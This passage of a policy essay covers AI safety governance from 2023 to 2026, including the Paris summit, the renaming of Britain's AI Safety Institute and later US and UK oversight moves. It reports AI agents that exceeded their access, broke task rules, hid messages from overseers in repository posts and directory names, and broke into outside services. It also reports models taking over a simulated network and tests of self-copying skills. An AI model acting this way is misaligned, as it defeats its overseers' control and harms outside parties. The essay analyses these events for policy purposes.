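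In her London speech of November 2023, Kamala Harris called on governments to address present harms as well as catastrophic ones. The Paris agenda gave more attention to present harms, covering jobs, energy and unequal access, but CSIS found few concrete measures on any of them. Governments had stopped concentrating on catastrophic risks without doing much more about present ones. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) heard a message of deregulation beneath the language of public interest.

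The summit's defenders could point to its side events. There were about 100, some of them on loss of control, and Bengio spoke at many. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here". The events kept researchers talking to one another, but they had been doing that before governments held summits. Some European officials told CSIS that they would rather end the summits and work through existing bodies.

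Wildeford warned in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* against treating the new mood as permanent. He wrote that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and that many people were now overcorrecting. His caution was justified. A speaker at a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations discussion called 2025 "kind of a dead year for safety" but said that in the spring of 2026 the US had turned towards slowing a model on safety grounds.

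### Lost progress against prevented harm

Vance and his critics disagreed most about whether the harm that safety rules prevent outweighs the progress they hold back. Vance's side had more tangible evidence. Companies were already paying to comply with European law, some had withdrawn products, and Europe had fewer leading AI companies than America. The critics were trying to prevent events that had mostly not happened, so they relied on experiments in which models behaved deceptively, expert assessments of what future systems might do, and forecasts that such systems would arrive soon.

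Vance did not estimate what it would cost to test frontier models before release, and Amodei did not estimate how much harm such tests would prevent, so neither side compared the two. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by Tech Policy Press, rejected the choice between opportunity and safety, saying, "You cannot have innovation without safety." That is plausible for aircraft, since few people would board them if they often crashed, but less obviously true of an AI model whose buyers benefit while other people bear the risk.

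The possible mistakes also differ in how easily governments could correct them. A government can repeal a rule that proves too strict but cannot undo an engineered pandemic. Repeal would still come too late for people who had needed a delayed medicine. R Street's best reply is that a lead lost to China might be just as hard to recover. Amodei also took that danger seriously, but he proposed controlling the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and saw no need to give up safety rules. He later recalled that Anthropic had publicly praised President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the administration was still drafting when Vance mentioned it in Paris, and had supported the administration's efforts to expand energy supply.

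The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including the kind of start-up Vance wanted to protect. Amodei was asking for disclosure and testing from the companies that build the most capable models. Vance's evidence is a reason to avoid broad laws that small companies cannot afford to follow, but a much weaker one to oppose a testing requirement that would apply to perhaps a dozen very rich companies.

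## Whether the change of emphasis changed policy: the renamed UK institute

### The announcement in Munich

Three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

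Kyle also linked the change to economic growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but says Britain must mitigate AI's risks to gain the prosperity he expects from it.

AISI also took on new work. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He named no country, but China's DeepSeek had achieved its success only weeks earlier.

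AISI would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Onwurah that his department dealt with those issues elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination in AI systems. It is unclear whether Whittemore commented on the renaming on air or in his newsletter.

### What the new name changed

Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament ten days later, he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. Their claim has considerable merit, because Sunak had argued for the Bletchley summit partly by citing the danger of weapons and cyber-attacks, and those were still at the top of Kyle's list.

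But AISI also changed its stated purposes. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes Politico's comparison of the old and new versions of AISI's website. AISI had removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and it no longer gave public accountability as a reason for testing models. Those phrases covered roughly the harms that Kamala Harris had wanted governments to treat as part of AI safety, though AISI may never have done much about them.

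Some people went further and took the renaming as a retreat from work on catastrophic risk. Transformer disagreed, though it saw the change primarily as an attempt to please Trump. It argued that Republicans who disliked work on bias would reject any policy that combined it with work on catastrophic risks, so ministers had given the latter a better chance of surviving by separating the two.

The distinction between motive and effect matters because a government can choose a name to flatter a foreign president while its scientists keep running the same tests. The evidence of motive is circumstantial but fairly strong. Vance had complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship, and Kyle now said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. AISI had no power over what anyone published, so the assurance was probably meant for American readers. In his statement to Parliament,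 Kyle also praised US companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

On the day of the renaming, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. This made the government a possible customer of a company whose models AISI tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warned against using superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" to approve systems before they were ready. She was especially worried about their use in defence, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. Her objection would also have applied under the old name, since AISI had depended on the companies' consent from the beginning.

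Loss of control is a better test of whether ministers had dropped safety, because of the dangers discussed at Bletchley it sounded least like ordinary crime or national security. The government's announcement did not include it among its examples, but Hogarth said the same day, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that AISI still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Kyle then told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report. He probably would not have raised the subject there if he had wanted to bury it.

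### AISI's record, and the American comparison

AISI's research after the renaming supports Hogarth. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. That July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. AISI puts the grant funding at more than £15 million. This is only part of AISI's budget and does not show how spending changed after February 2025, but AISI would not have started either project if it had given up on loss of control.

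Its best-known recent result, on hacking, was published on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The two OpenAI models took over a hardened imitation of a company network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

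AISI published an alarming finding about one of the largest American AI companies, which is evidence against the idea that it had become lenient to please such companies. That evidence is weaker because OpenAI had already rated the models "Critical" for cyber risk. Whittemore had listed Astra's crossing of a critical cybersecurity threshold among his headlines on 2 September. Hacking was within AISI's remit under both names, so the finding doesn't show whether the renaming narrowed that remit.

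The United States made a sharper break. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to keep evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Kyle had promised growth, but he did not ask AISI to resist foreign regulation. Transformer had predicted that other governments would follow Britain in talking about "AI security", but the American name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Both governments kept testing for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the word "safety" had become more of a liability than the testing itself.

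Britain's failure to legislate is more awkward for Kyle. Before the renaming, ministers had told Parliament that they would place binding requirements on the few companies with the most powerful AI systems and strengthen AISI's role. The weekend before he went to Munich, Kyle told *The Times* that the law would make companies submit their models for testing before release, and that he was confident Trump would not object. By December 2026 there was still no such law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published that month by Business Quarter, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come first.

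Britain's delay in passing an AI law is better evidence that it gave way to Washington or to the companies than the removal of "Safety" from the institute's name. The delay is not conclusive evidence, because governments postpone bills for many reasons, but without a law AISI still needed the companies' consent.

### Foreseen dangers and observed ones

AISI exists because governments in 2023 decided to prepare for dangers that had mostly not happened yet. Whittemore has since questioned that way of making policy, in response to an incident at OpenAI rather than anything AISI did.

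He told the story in The AI Daily Brief's *The Right Way to Worry About AI* (2026), an episode of 7 August, using accounts of a talk that OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton gave at the Black Hat security conference. In May, while training and testing an unreleased model, OpenAI set its agents security tasks they could not solve within the rules. The agents found ways around the rules and began leaving messages for one another in an internal software repository. The messages grew into a message board where the agents shared exploits and assigned work. OpenAI revoked the credentials they had used to post, and by early July it believed the problem was over. But the agents found another way to communicate, using the names of newly created directories.

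In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says they had roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services. PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) says there were hundreds of agents and notes similar events at Anthropic and Meta. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" anthropomorphizes the agents and hides more important issues. Whittemore partly agreed, allowing that weak guardrails or human mistakes might explain much of what happened.

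METR published its own investigation on 26 August, which CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* lists as further reading. The next day Whittemore released "How We Deal With Rogue AI", which claims that safeguards must grow out of observed problems, not imagined futures. His notes give the claim without the reasoning, but he had explained much of the reasoning, speaking for himself, in his closing comments on 7 August.

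He argued that it had always been clear AI would become more powerful, so the real question was whether people could handle it. In his view, most doomsday scenarios assume that dangerous capabilities arrive unnoticed, leaving no time to redesign institutions. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had described its failure in detail, and researchers, journalists and politicians were arguing about what to do. "This conversation is what was supposed to happen," he said. He wanted a slow and messy process of fixing technical and institutional weaknesses, and warned against "hastily composed technically unsophisticated legislation".

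This is a reasonable account of how people make many technologies safer, and the incident partly supports it. Nobody drafting a law at the time of Bletchley would have thought to forbid agents from passing notes in directory names. But the argument depends on people noticing problems early and fixing them, and OpenAI noticed this problem but wrongly believed its fix had worked. The public heard about the message board only after the agents had attacked another company. In a post that The AI Daily Brief quoted at length, a commentator called Fleeting Bits asked whether OpenAI had seen this kind of behaviour before and, if so, why it had not warned anyone.

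A more serious reply is that some harms leave no chance to learn from them. Whittemore read out a version of this argument in the same episode, when discussing a study by Stanford University and the Arc Institute. Researchers trained a model called Evo on DNA and used it to generate about 700,000 candidate sequences, some of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. They left human viruses out of the training data, but no regulator had required them to. Theo Jaffe, a self-described techno-optimist who dislikes regulation, said that where the upside is limited and the downside unlimited, "you really just have to be proactive". Rune, of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to loss of control in a post, finding the damage so far acceptable but fearing systems that could copy themselves and do more harm as they became more intelligent.

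Whittemore responded to the virus study by saying that Evo was a specialised model whose makers could not choose what kind of virus it produced. That is a good reason not to panic about Evo, but it does not answer Jaffe, who was talking about what to do before someone builds a model without those limits.

Whittemore conceded much of the point. He called himself about as strong an advocate of AI as one could find, but said he could "100% guarantee" that people would decide some uses of AI were not worth the risk. But people who forbid a use before it has hurt anyone are acting on an imagined future. His two statements are consistent only if he meant that observation should guide the design of safeguards, and that society may still rule out a few things in advance. That position is more defensible than the line in his notes, and much closer to the one governments took at Bletchley.

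Whittemore's material for his episode on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees in July, included a comment by the policy writer Dean Ball, who did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI development but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. The episode's automated summary also attributes the line "Once power is handed to the government, it does not come back" to Whittemore, though he may have been reading someone else's post. If the words are his, they help to explain his wariness of early legislation.

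AISI's work makes the choice between foreseen and observed dangers less stark. Its staff have to imagine a danger to design a test for it, such as a simulated company network, and the test then gives them something to observe before anyone gets hurt. The testing can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents got loose during tests of the same general kind, and it works only for dangers that someone has thought to look for.

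### Safety returns to government agendas

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. As in Paris, the title did not include the word "safety". The incidents that summer provided a stronger push.

In Washington, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*, it would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Other members of Congress demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of those companies and Meta to pause development. The bill responds to an observed failure, as Whittemore would want, but it is broad enough to cover failures nobody has seen.

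On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, as Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Many of the executives present had already called for a slowdown, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

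That is a fair warning, but outside review would still improve on the Seoul commitments, under which companies largely judged themselves. Much depends on who chooses the reviewers and what they may publish. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Nineteen months after Vance's speech in Paris, his administration was asking companies to submit to safety reviews, though it had not made the reviews a legal requirement.

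Whittemore was following the question of who should regulate the companies. In late August his headlines had included the stalling of a proposed self-regulatory body. Twelve days after the accord he released The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026), which has a segment of about three minutes on self-regulation and government oversight. He probably had the accord in mind, but his notes do not mention it or show which side he favoured. It is unclear whether he covered the Indian summit or Burnham's proposals.

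Burnham made those proposals on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He asked other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. A British prime minister's appeal was again mainly about loss of control. AISI may also have moved closer to him. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, but AISI's own website places it in the science department.

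Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure should appeal to Whittemore, because governments can base safeguards on observed problems only if companies report them. OpenAI made its account of its agents public voluntarily, in a conference talk.
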